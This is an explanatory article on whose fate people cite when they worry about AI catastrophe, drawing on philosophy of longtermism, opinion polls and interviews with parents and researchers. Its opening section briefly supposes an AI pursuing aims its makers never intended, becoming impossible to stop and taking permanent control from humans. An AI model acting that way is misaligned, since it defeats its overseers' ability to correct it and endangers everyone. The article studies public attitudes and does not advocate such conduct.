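# Self-interest and concern for one's own children as stated reasons for worrying about AI catastrophe

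## What does it mean to fear AI catastrophe for yourself, your children or humanity's future?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control of events away from humans. Extinction is the extreme case. Writers on the subject usually describe two ways this could happen. People could use a powerful system to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a pathogen, or a system could pursue aims its makers never intended and become impossible to stop. Some people who fear such an event cite the danger to themselves or their children, some cite the danger to everyone now living, and others cite the centuries of human life that would never happen.

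Many of the people who warn of AI catastrophe build the technology. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that people in the industry earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed. He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

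Other estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, though Hinton calls all such figures wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the AI systems of its day could not cause humanity to lose control. These numbers refer to different events over different periods, and they don't show whose loss worries each forecaster most.

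### Four objects of worry

Someone who takes the warnings seriously may fear for their own life, for their children and family, for everyone now alive, or for the long-run future, meaning the lives and achievements that could follow in the centuries and millennia after everyone now alive has died. Public statements switch between these. Coxon wrote of "our lives", and a day later Senator Bernie Sanders, endorsing the same warning, said that AI could threaten "the future of humanity".

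Scott Alexander argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that AI that does not share human aims might kill "you and everyone you know", which gives a reader under about 50 reason to worry even without considering descendants in the year 30,000. Other people worry about their children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN story, opens with a mother, Molly Kinder, coming across extinction warnings on social media as she walks home from dropping her children at elementary school. In the online discussion *Is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff*, a parent of two toddlers reasons that the children might well live to 110, so dangerous superhuman AI will almost certainly arrive in their lifetimes.

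Partial concern gives special or sole weight to oneself, one's family or the people now alive. It need not be selfish. Someone who would give up a great deal to save strangers on another continent, but doesn't care whether anybody lives in the year 3000, still has partial concern in this sense.

Extinction would destroy all four objects together, but lesser catastrophes would not. An event that killed half of humanity might spare a given worrier and their children, and might leave the long-run future largely intact if the survivors rebuilt. Conversely, William MacAskill, a philosopher who replied to Alexander at length, worries about a future in which AI does what its makers want and nobody dies, but the makers use it to make bad values permanent. He thinks much of the future's potential value might be lost that way, though this might matter little to a parent who wants only for their children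 to reach old age.

### Longtermism and person-affecting views

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority. MacAskill distinguishes it from strong longtermism, which holds that protecting future generations is *the* key moral priority of our time, and says he prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident of it. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today. If their lives matter as ours do, and present choices can affect whether they get to live, then most of the loss from extinction would be the future lives it prevented.

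Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so preventing possible people from existing is not in itself a loss. On such a view, extinction is still terrible because it kills everyone alive at the time, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse, since those people never exist to be harmed. Impersonal views also count the value the future would have contained, regardless of who would have lived in it.

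Philosophers divide person-affecting views further, which matters here because an AI catastrophe might not cause extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a weak version, under which everyone who ever actually exists counts, including people not yet born. If AI takes permanent control and people live on for a thousand years in wretched conditions, their suffering counts under the weak version because they will exist. If AI instead kills everybody, no later people will exist, so only the victims count.

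On the strong version, an act harms a person only if that same person would otherwise have been better off, which rules out harm even to descendants who live wretched lives. Who comes to exist depends on who meets whom and when they conceive a child. The encyclopedia cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would otherwise not exist. An AI takeover would change human lives far more than a student exchange. Within a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without it, so nobody could complain that it had made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it is one reason many of them think any plausible account of what we owe the future must be at least partly impersonal.

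Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses "person-affecting" more narrowly still, for a perspective that considers only the interests of people who exist now. That usage fits the first three objects of worry closely but not perfectly. One objection in the online discussion of the paper was that living people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, as well as more years for themselves. People alive today hold these wishes, but the wishes are partly about what happens after they die. So a person can care about the long-run future without holding any theory on which unborn people have claims.

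### Grandchildren or the year 12,000?

MacAskill's short definition of longtermism, like many polls and speeches, uses the phrase "the interests of future generations". This can mean one's own grandchildren, some of whom may already be at school, or people ten thousand years away. Research on intergenerational justice, including Gentile and Sacconi's (2026) discussion of reciprocity, distinguishes overlapping generations, who are alive at the same time for a while, from generations who never meet. A grandmother and her grandson know each other and can help each other, but nobody alive knows who will exist in the year 12,000, and those people can do nothing for us in return.

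This ambiguity affects how one reads the evidence. In defending longtermism as a message for the public, MacAskill cited tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the best-liked statements included one about threats to "your children or grandchildren" and another about the children of our grandchildren's children. If a 40-year-old parent has a 10-year-old child, and each generation has children at 30, the great-great-grandchild will be born in about 80 years, when the child would be 90 and could still be alive. Approval of the second statement is therefore good evidence that people's concern for their family extends some way into the future, but weak evidence that they care about the long-run future. MacAskill conceded that the messages dealt with a nearer future.

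### Why the expected date matters

A catastrophe threatens more or fewer of the four objects depending on when it comes. Bostrom estimates that people now alive have roughly 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the global median age (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. Children have more years left on average. The table uses the example of a 40-year-old with a five-year-old child.

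| Catastrophe expected in | The worrier | The child | Everyone now alive | The long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Probably alive, at 60 | Almost certainly alive, at 25 | Most still living | Threatened |
| 70 years | Almost certainly dead | Probably alive, at 75 | Mainly today's children, grown old | Threatened |
| 200 years | Dead | Dead | None left | Threatened |

When people discussed AI catastrophe as a problem for the next century, worrying about it suggested an unusual interest in posterity, but it no longer does now that forecasts are shorter. When Alexander wrote in 2022, he had a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Coxon and Hubinger speak of this decade and the next. With dates this close, the same post can equally alarm a committed longtermist and a parent who cares about nobody outside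 the family, so alarm alone doesn't show whether someone fears for themselves, their children or humanity's future.

Whether people fear for themselves, their children or humanity's future also affects how they respond when circumstances change. MacAskill's reply to Alexander gives two examples. If AI progress slows and the danger moves many decades away, people who joined the cause out of fear for their own lives may lose interest, whereas a longtermist would carry on or turn to the next threat to the far future. And if people who care mainly about the present generation come to believe that AI could cure their diseases and greatly lengthen their lives, they may decide that the risk is worth taking and want AI sooner. Bostrom has since argued, from the standpoint of existing people, that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting for such benefits, so fear for the living does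 not necessarily lead people to support slowing AI down.

### Reasons, motives and justifications

The reason a person states for a worry can differ from the motive behind it, and both can differ from an argument that would justify it. The parent of toddlers shows how easily these mix. The parent cites love for the children and the length of their lives, but the same message describes a "slightly visceral" fear that grew with the pace of news about AI breakthroughs and the prospect of mass unemployment. Perhaps the news came first and thinking about the children's lifespans made the fear more specific, though the parent may not know. Whether the worry is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is within those lifetimes, however sincere the love.

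People also choose reasons to suit an audience. Alexander says that philosophers who are moved by longtermism should say so, but that with everyone else he would lead with the danger to the listener, because that argument depends on fewer disputed premises. This may be good advice on persuasion, but it means that a campaigner who talks about "you and your family" may be motivated by something else. MacAskill objects to promoting a cause through reasons other than one's own, and gives the example of telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may replace beef with more chicken, which is a bad result if the real concern was animals.

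Suspicion goes further with AI companies, whose warnings skeptics have long treated as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, critics see either hypocrisy or marketing when a company warns of disaster while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and claimed that executives and senior researchers do the opposite, softening their language for the press and admitting fear in private. Outsiders cannot easily check either account.

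People can accept a justification without being motivated by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the question of whether people have duties to future generations from what would move them to fulfil those duties, and notes that people are likely to fulfil them less reliably when the beneficiaries are remote and unknown. Someone may therefore accept the argument for longtermism but feel little about it, while fear for their daughter keeps them awake. A philosopher can also work out what follows from a view without holding it. Bostrom's paper does this for a view concerned with existing people, and leaves the impersonal perspective to later work.

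Worry also differs from priority ranking, which is where a person places AI risk among issues competing for attention or money. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of American adults were concerned about extinction from AI, but more were worried about several other threats, as 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* points out. Similarly, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an estimate in which saving present lives makes extinction risk a contender for the top issue, but not clearly the top one.

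### Evidence that could tell the objects apart

The simplest approach is to ask separately about harm to you, your family, people in your country and people born centuries from now, which avoids the problem with the phrase "future generations". The answers show whom people expect AI to hurt, but not quite whose fate matters most to them, since a person may expect to die in a catastrophe and care far more about what happens to their son. Open-ended questions come closer to showing this because respondents bring up children or humanity unprompted, but their answers are still stated reasons, with all the difficulties above.

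Comparing groups relies less on people's own accounts of why they worry. If fear for one's children drives the worry, parents should worry more than otherwise similar people without children. The comparison has to account for age, sex and religion, which also differ between the two groups. Age can also help test whether self-interest explains the worry, since a woman of 85 who expects the catastrophe in 2050 is unlikely to fear for her own life.

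Experiments can go further by changing one thing at a time. Researchers might give randomly chosen groups warnings that differ only in who the victim is, or only in whether the catastrophe is 20 or 200 years away. If readers given the later date are much less worried, the worry about the earlier date was mostly for people now alive, provided that both groups find their dates equally believable.

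## Whom do people expect AI to harm?

Most polls about AI ask whether people are worried but not whom they are worried for. The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is an exception. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports its results for late 2021 and spring 2023. Each time, about 1,200 American adults said whether they agreed with three statements that began "Robots/AIs may be harmful to" and each named a different possible victim.

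| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to..." | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "me personally" | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 |
| "people in the USA" | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 |
| "future generations of people" | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 |

Respondents' expectations of harm to themselves and to other Americans differed more (by about 12 points in 2023) than their expectations of harm to Americans and to later generations (about 4 points).

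Logic explains some of the first gap. Everyone who took the survey lives in the United States, so anyone who expects AI to harm them personally should also agree that it may harm people in the USA. But a plumber who thinks AI will ruin translators can consistently expect it to harm people in the USA without expecting it to harm him. "Future generations" is a larger group still, and its members will live with more powerful machines. The three figures therefore fall in the order one would expect if people had simply thought about the sizes of the groups.

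The statements are also weak. "May be harmful" covers anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to extinction, and respondents only have to think the harm is possible to agree. The 58.7% who agreed in 2023 that AI may be harmful to them therefore include, in unknown proportions, people who fear being killed and people who worry about lesser harms such as stolen passwords.

The three harm statements in the main AIMS survey may have specified "sentient" AIs, meaning AIs that can feel happiness or suffering. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes an extra AIMS survey from the summer of 2023 that reused items from the main one, including the harm statements. It reports that the reused items had originally specified "sentient" AIs and that the extra survey dropped the word. But the 2025 paper quotes the main survey's harm statements without "sentient" and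 treats them as a measure of how threatened people feel by AI in general. The 2025 paper is probably the better guide because it discusses these three statements specifically. If the word did appear, many respondents were judging a machine they thought did not yet exist, since only 19% in 2023 believed that any current AI was sentient.

The evidence for a rise between the two years is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that the two waves used the same method apart from a small change in how people entered dates. The sense of threat from AI was one of only nine measures, out of 93 compared, that changed significantly. ChatGPT came out between the waves, in November 2022.

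### Expecting harm to someone and worrying for their sake

AIMS asked whom AI may harm, not whose fate matters most to the respondent, so the top figure for future generations doesn't show that people care about them most. A retired accountant might be sure that AI will make life worse for people in the next century and not worry about it. She might also put the chance that an AI-assisted fraud will empty her savings at only one in fifty, yet check her account every morning. She would agree that AI may harm future generations, but her worry would be almost entirely for herself. A longtermist, who worries mainly about future generations, could give the same answers to all three statements.

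"Future generations of people" is also as ambiguous here as in MacAskill's definition of longtermism. None of the three statements mentions the respondent's children or family, so a parent who worries only about their young child has to express that worry through "people in the USA" or "future generations", or leave it out.

Survey questions that do mention children are usually about something other than catastrophe. The polling company YouGov found that 79% of Americans were concerned about the effect of technology in general on children's development, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The first figure suggests that people worry a good deal when asked about children, but a parent's concern about what a phone does to a teenager's attention is very different from a fear that the teenager may not live to 30.

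### Effects on society and on one's own life

Several polls from 2026 asked separately about AI's effects on society and on the respondent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February what impact they expected AI to have on each over the next 20 years. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens similar questions around the start of April, without specifying a time frame.

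| Expected effect of AI | On society | On the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: negative | 40% | 31% |
| Pew Research Center: positive | 16% | 23% |
| YouGov: negative | 46% | 28% |
| YouGov: positive | 31% | 31% |

In both polls fewer people expect harm to themselves than to society, but the gap is twice as wide in YouGov's. YouGov's other answers help explain why. When asked about their own lives rather than society, more respondents chose "neither positive nor negative" or said they were not sure. The share expecting a positive effect was the same for both, so the people who are gloomier about society don't, on the whole, expect to do well personally. Many Americans also seem to think AI will have a large effect, but mostly on other people, since 61% thought it would affect society a lot and only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot.

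More of Pew's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on themselves (23%) than on society (16%), so at least some think they will gain from AI even though its effect on society will be bad or mixed.

YouGov also found that 64% of all respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Among those with a job, 41% thought it would reduce jobs in their own industry, and 36% were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. Only 2% said that AI had already done this to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported a similar pattern in April of that year, when Americans expected AI to cause job losses but workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear. The share of Americans who expect fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac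 University Poll (2026).

In September 2026, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their "day-to-day lives", while 34% expected more good than harm. The share expecting harm is far above the 28% and 31% in the YouGov and Pew polls, most likely because of the answer choices. YouGov and Pew both offered a middle option, which more than a quarter of respondents chose when asked about themselves. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, so people who expected slight net harm had to give the same answer as those who expected ruin.

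People's answers depend on which effects of AI a poll asks about, as well as on who would be harmed. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara 2026, for Fox News) reports an April poll in which voters said whether AI helps or hurts various things. "Hurts" led by 35 points on job creation in the United States and by 15 on the national economy, but by only 5 on people's daily lives. That last item was about people in general, so voters were not exempting themselves when they gave a milder answer. Perhaps "daily life" makes people think of small, useful things AI does. If so, some of the difference between answers about "society" and "your own life" in other polls arises because the first phrase brings to mind unemployment and propaganda, and the second brings to mind help with an email. That part of the difference would exist even if people thought themselves no safer than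 anyone else.

Some of the most widely quoted figures don't show whom people expect AI to harm. Gallup found in 2026 that 52% of American adults think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% think it does more good. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. People could give these answers because they fear for their salary, their children or humanity. In the same poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The totals don't show which of these concerns leads people to want slower development.

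### Polls about the survival of humanity

Polls differ even more on how many people worry about AI harming humanity as a whole. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. About six months earlier, YouGov found 45% concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", including 18% who were very concerned.

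Part of the difference must be wording. A person can believe that AI could potentially threaten human survival and still believe that humanity will survive, whereas YouGov's question is about humanity actually ending. Events probably contributed too, since Quinnipiac polled just after the September warnings from Coxon and others, and YouGov polled before them. Without a poll that used the same wording before and after the warnings, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Answers to YouGov's question have barely changed since April 2023, when the figure was 46% in a poll of more than 20,000 adults.

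A Politico poll, also from September 2026, asked how large the risk is. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) puts the total at 63%, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds see at least a moderate risk. The breakdown is less certain. *Anket*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk seriously high and a third called it moderate. Those figures add up to about 70% rather than 63%, so the total is safer to use. In any version, the largest single group chose "moderate", so Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the results.

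Asking people how "concerned" they are mixes probability with importance. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%. One says she is very concerned because everyone would die, and the other says he is not very concerned because it almost certainly won't happen. Their answers differ even though they agree about the risk. The supplementary AIMS survey of 2023 avoided this problem by asking whether AI "is likely to cause human extinction", and 47.9% agreed. This probably overestimates how many Americans expect extinction, because it excludes people who had no opinion and because people tend to agree with survey statements.

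Some people who fear for humanity are thinking of human misuse of AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so that fear is common even though it is not most people's main concern.

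YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Extinction would kill both groups, so a difference in personal danger can't explain why their levels of concern diverged. Liberals may have heard more of the warnings or found them more believable, or they may have come to distrust AI companies and the government that promotes them. In any of these cases, their answers reflect their views of AI and the people in charge of it at least as much as fear for their own lives.

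### Why personal risk looks smaller

People judged their own risks to be lower than society's long before anyone polled them about AI. In *The Mass Media and Judgments of Risk*, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook (1984) proposed that this happens because news reports change people's beliefs about a danger to society, such as how common a crime is, much more than their estimates of their own risk. To judge their own risk, people rely more on their own experience and that of people they know.

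The job figures fit this account well. Almost two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 2% say they have already lost work or pay because of it, so for most people the belief must come from news and conversation. The AIMS figures fit less well. Respondents in 2023 reported more exposure to stories about AI than those in 2021, so on this account the figure for people in the USA should have risen faster than the personal one. Instead, the personal figure rose by 8 points and the figure for people in the USA by 6. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so this does not prove that the personal figure rose faster, but both figures clearly rose. One possible reason is that ChatGPT gave millions of people direct experience of AI while news coverage was growing.

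Another explanation is optimism bias, the tendency to think bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that students on average rated their own chances of misfortunes such as serious illness as lower than their classmates' chances. Although any one student might have been right, they could not all be at lower risk than average.

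The AI polls can't establish that people have the same bias, because a gap between the personal and societal figures may be reasonable. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, 64% of people could correctly predict fewer jobs while nine in ten workers correctly expected to keep theirs. To detect a bias, a pollster would have to ask workers what share of jobs they expect AI to eliminate and how likely they are to lose their own. If the answers averaged 20% and 5%, workers would on average be underestimating their own risk, given the job losses they predicted.

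Unlike other harms, extinction would spare no one. Anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everybody within 20 years, and who otherwise expects to live that long, must accept at least a 10% chance that AI will kill them. People's judgements of personal and societal risk should therefore match when the harm is extinction, but in the polls they differ. In YouGov's poll, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while only 28% expected its effects on their own lives to be negative, so at least 17%, or about one in six, were concerned about the end of humanity but did not expect negative effects on their own lives. In Quinnipiac's September poll, the same subtraction (73% minus 53%) gives at least one in five.

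People can consistently worry about extinction and expect AI to improve their own lives. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of improving medicine can honestly report both, because the question about their own life asks what *will* happen. Others may have taken "your own life" or "day-to-day" to mean work and shopping. Optimism bias may lead some to think of extinction as something that happens to others. And some may expect extinction to come after their own death. Only this last group is clearly worried about somebody other than themselves, and its size depends on when people think the catastrophe will happen.

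### When do people expect extinction?

The polls of September 2026 don't show when respondents expect a disaster. Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems" and Politico asked whether AI might one day destroy humanity, so someone who expects disaster in 2029 could give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2290. Coxon and Hubinger had just warned the public that the danger lay within about a decade, but these polls don't show whether people accepted that timing along with the warning.

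An April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, the research group whose message tests MacAskill cited, asked American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. It estimated that 9% thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. Both shares are much lower than the 46% who told YouGov that month that they were concerned, which suggests that many of the concerned people thought extinction was unlikely or more than 50 years away.

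About 13% of Americans thought extinction moderately likely within 50 years but not within 10. That danger is largely personal for a 30-year-old in the group, but mostly affects other people for a 65-year-old. Someone who believes in a steady 1% risk every year faces a total risk of about 10% over 10 years and about 40% over 50, and could easily call only the second "moderately likely". So the 13% don't necessarily expect extinction at a particular time between 2033 and 2073.

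AIMS respondents in 2023 gave a median estimate of five years until sentient AI arrives, excluding those who thought it never would. Most of them could expect to be alive then. Fewer people agreed that AI may harm "me personally" than that it may harm future generations, but probably not because they thought advanced AI would come too late to affect them.

Many Americans also expect the world to end soon for reasons unrelated to AI. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues found that about a third of Americans think it will end in their lifetime. That is more than the 22% who told Rethink Priorities that AI-caused extinction was moderately likely within 50 years, but Billet's question covers every cause, including nuclear war and the fulfilment of religious prophecy. People in this third expect the end of the world to affect them and usually their children too. They also have less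 reason than most to worry about AI's effect on the long-run future, because someone who is sure the world will end by 2060 anyway thinks AI could shorten anyone's life by a few decades at most.

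## What reasons do people give in their own words, and can those reasons be trusted?

Pollsters usually ask people to choose from prewritten answers, while interviewers let them explain a worry in their own words. Some of the parents CNN interviewed about the extinction warnings in September 2026 explained their worries by talking about their children.

Molly Kinder, the mother walking home from the school, left the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, to start an organization concerned with AI's effects on jobs. She knew the subject professionally, but she told Shammas, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." She was a block from the door where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder, who is 46 and has three children, said that her main task since becoming a mother, like that of every other parent and any animal, had been to "nurture these kids and keep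 them alive".

The story also features Liz Black, a writer outside Philadelphia. She thought for a long time about climate change before deciding to have a child, according to *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor*, a Turkish retelling (Kalaycı, 2026). When she had her son three and a half years ago, it didn't occur to her that superintelligent computers might end humanity, but now the fear keeps coming back. She feels that a group of people is holding everyone hostage, so her concern extends beyond her son to everybody alive.

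Other mothers look for support on online forums and ask what it means to have brought children into such a world. One mother from North Carolina went to Washington to press her representatives to stop AI development. Many of these parents also worry about how AI affects the children who grow up with it, and would do so even if nobody thought extinction was possible. Kinder thinks the instinct to protect children is a strong motive for action, so she wants mothers to organize and has suggested a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk.

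Interviews like these show that some people hold a reason, but not how many do. Shammas was writing about parents, so the story would not have included a childless 25-year-old who fears for his own life, or a philosopher who worries about people living 10,000 years from now. Even if only one American parent in a thousand felt as Kinder does, a reporter would have tens of thousands of them to choose from.

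### What Americans wrote when Pew asked

To learn how common a reason is, someone has to put the same question to a random sample and sort the answers. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, came close to doing this. In June 2025 they surveyed 5,023 American adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew then asked half of the sample for reasons. In that half, 1,515 people had given a high rating, and Pew invited them to write down the main reason for it. Pew Research Center (2025) lists the categories into which its researchers sorted the answers. These are the largest:

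| Main reason for rating AI's risks high | Share |
|---|---|
| AI weakens human abilities and connections | 27% |
| AI makes information less accurate or harder to trust | 18% |
| Humans may not be able to control AI | 17% |
| Criminals and others will misuse AI | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or of technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy or cybersecurity | 5% |
| No answer | 16% |

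The full list adds up to well over 100%, so the researchers must have put some answers into more than one category.

Most answers about AI catastrophe fall under Pew's category of control, which it divides into "AI taking over" (9%) and "no control over AI" (8%). These percentages cover only the 57% of adults who rated the risks high, so the 9% who wrote about a takeover are about 5% of all adults. That is far below the 45% who told YouGov in 2026 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Much of the gap comes from the form of the question. YouGov named the danger and asked whether people were concerned about it, while Pew's respondents had to think of it themselves and consider it the main one. Someone who worries about both extinction and fake videos might well write about the videos because he saw one last week. Pew also asked its question more than a year before the warnings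 from Coxon and Hubinger.

Even the 17% includes people who weren't thinking of a catastrophe. To illustrate the category, Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) quotes a man in his sixties who expects society to regulate AI too slowly to soften the upheaval it causes. He thinks the upheaval could affect everyone, but he doesn't mention anyone dying.

Pew's categories don't record who would suffer. A longtermist, a retired man who fears for his own last years, and Kinder could all have written that AI will take over, and Pew would have counted them in the same 9%. One respondent, a teacher in her forties, feared that children would lose the chance to develop curiosity and critical thinking, and Pew quotes her among the people who think AI weakens human abilities. Other answers about children may be in that category or others, but Pew has not published a count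 of them, or of answers about respondents' own lives, people now alive or the distant future.

A researcher could produce that count by rereading the answers with those four headings in mind. The count would probably still understate concern for oneself and one's family, because Pew asked about risks "for society". A mother who is afraid for her son has to restate that fear as a risk to society to answer the question.

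Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that a "notable share" of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though she gave no figure. In the first film, a machine tries to kill a woman so that her son will never be born. In the second, a spaceship's computer kills members of its crew. Yam thinks such films prepared people to fear AI decades before chatbots existed, and she couldn't recall any film that portrayed smartphones as sinister. A respondent who writes "Terminator" gives a recognizable reason for thinking AI is dangerous, but doesn't say whose death they fear.

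### What insiders and campaigners say

The best-known statements about extinction come from people who work on AI, and many of them describe the event without explaining why it would be bad. According to Axios, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. A longtermist or someone who cares only about people alive today could have written either message. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The statement gave no reason, which made it easy for people with different reasons to sign.

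Others have been more explicit. In March 2023, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for about two decades and wanted a worldwide halt to training the largest systems. He quoted an email from his partner about a girl called Nina, who had just lost a tooth. That same day, his partner had seen how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did on standardized tests, and the two events together had overwhelmed her. Yudkowsky wrote that when insiders talk about the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she won't get to grow up, it is too late for political maneuvering over a six-month pause.

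The email is more reliable evidence of what frightened Yudkowsky's partner than the article is of what frightened him. She wrote to someone close to her and gave permission to print her words only afterwards, so she wasn't trying to persuade the public. Yudkowsky was trying to persuade the public, and he may have chosen the passage because it would move readers. The article also predicts that everyone on Earth will die, so even in that passage the child is an example of a much larger loss.

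Two of the most famous AI researchers have said that they fear for their families more than for themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the AI safety nonprofit LawZero in 2025, wrote that he is moved by love for his children and for all children, not by fear for himself. Geoffrey Hinton told an interviewer in 2025 that he would be all right at 77, but that he didn't like to think about what might happen to his children, his nieces and nephews, and their children.

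Some campaigners speak mainly for people alive today. Resistbot's *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development* is an open letter to state governors and legislators with 133 signatures. The writer, who claims no expertise in AI, cites the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and explains that "everyone" means "you and me, Democrats and Republicans, all of us". The letter appeals to a duty of care that people owe one another and doesn't mention the writer's children or future generations.

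Explicit concern for the long-run future is easiest to find among philosophers and in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord dedicated *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, partly to the trillions of people who might yet exist. But someone who believes the long-run future matters most can also be afraid for a particular person. One parent in the movement has written that, intellectually, the worst thing about AI risk is the possible loss of value across the universe for trillions of years, but that the feelings it causes are very often about a young son who might not reach adulthood.

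That parent also describes being surprisingly reassured when a friend pointed out that AI might on average lengthen the boy's life, since it could extend it so much if things go well. This thought would not much comfort someone grieving over the lost trillions of years. What comforts people may therefore be a better guide to what they fear than the reason they give when asked. If Pew had asked this parent for a "main reason", the parent could honestly have named either the son or the universe.

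Nobody seems to have counted how often activists give each reason. Members of PauseAI and StopAI, two groups that campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI, speak to reporters, but the groups choose whom to put forward and reporters choose whom to quote, so the people quoted may not be typical. A survey of members would be better evidence, though only about people committed enough to join.

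Actions can show that a belief is sincere because they take more commitment than words. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told *The Atlantic* that he had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around by then. That is good evidence that he expects a catastrophe soon, but little evidence of whose fate troubles him most. Someone who expects to die before retirement has no reason to save for it, whether he worries mainly about himself or about future generations.

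### Do people know why they worry?

Even if everyone quoted so far was sincere, they could be wrong about their own motives. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed other people's experiments and several of their own. In one of these, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

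In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. When asked why, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, so they infer them from common sense about what would make somebody act that way. As evidence, they cited studies in which outsiders who had only heard about the situation guessed the same causes that the participants reported.

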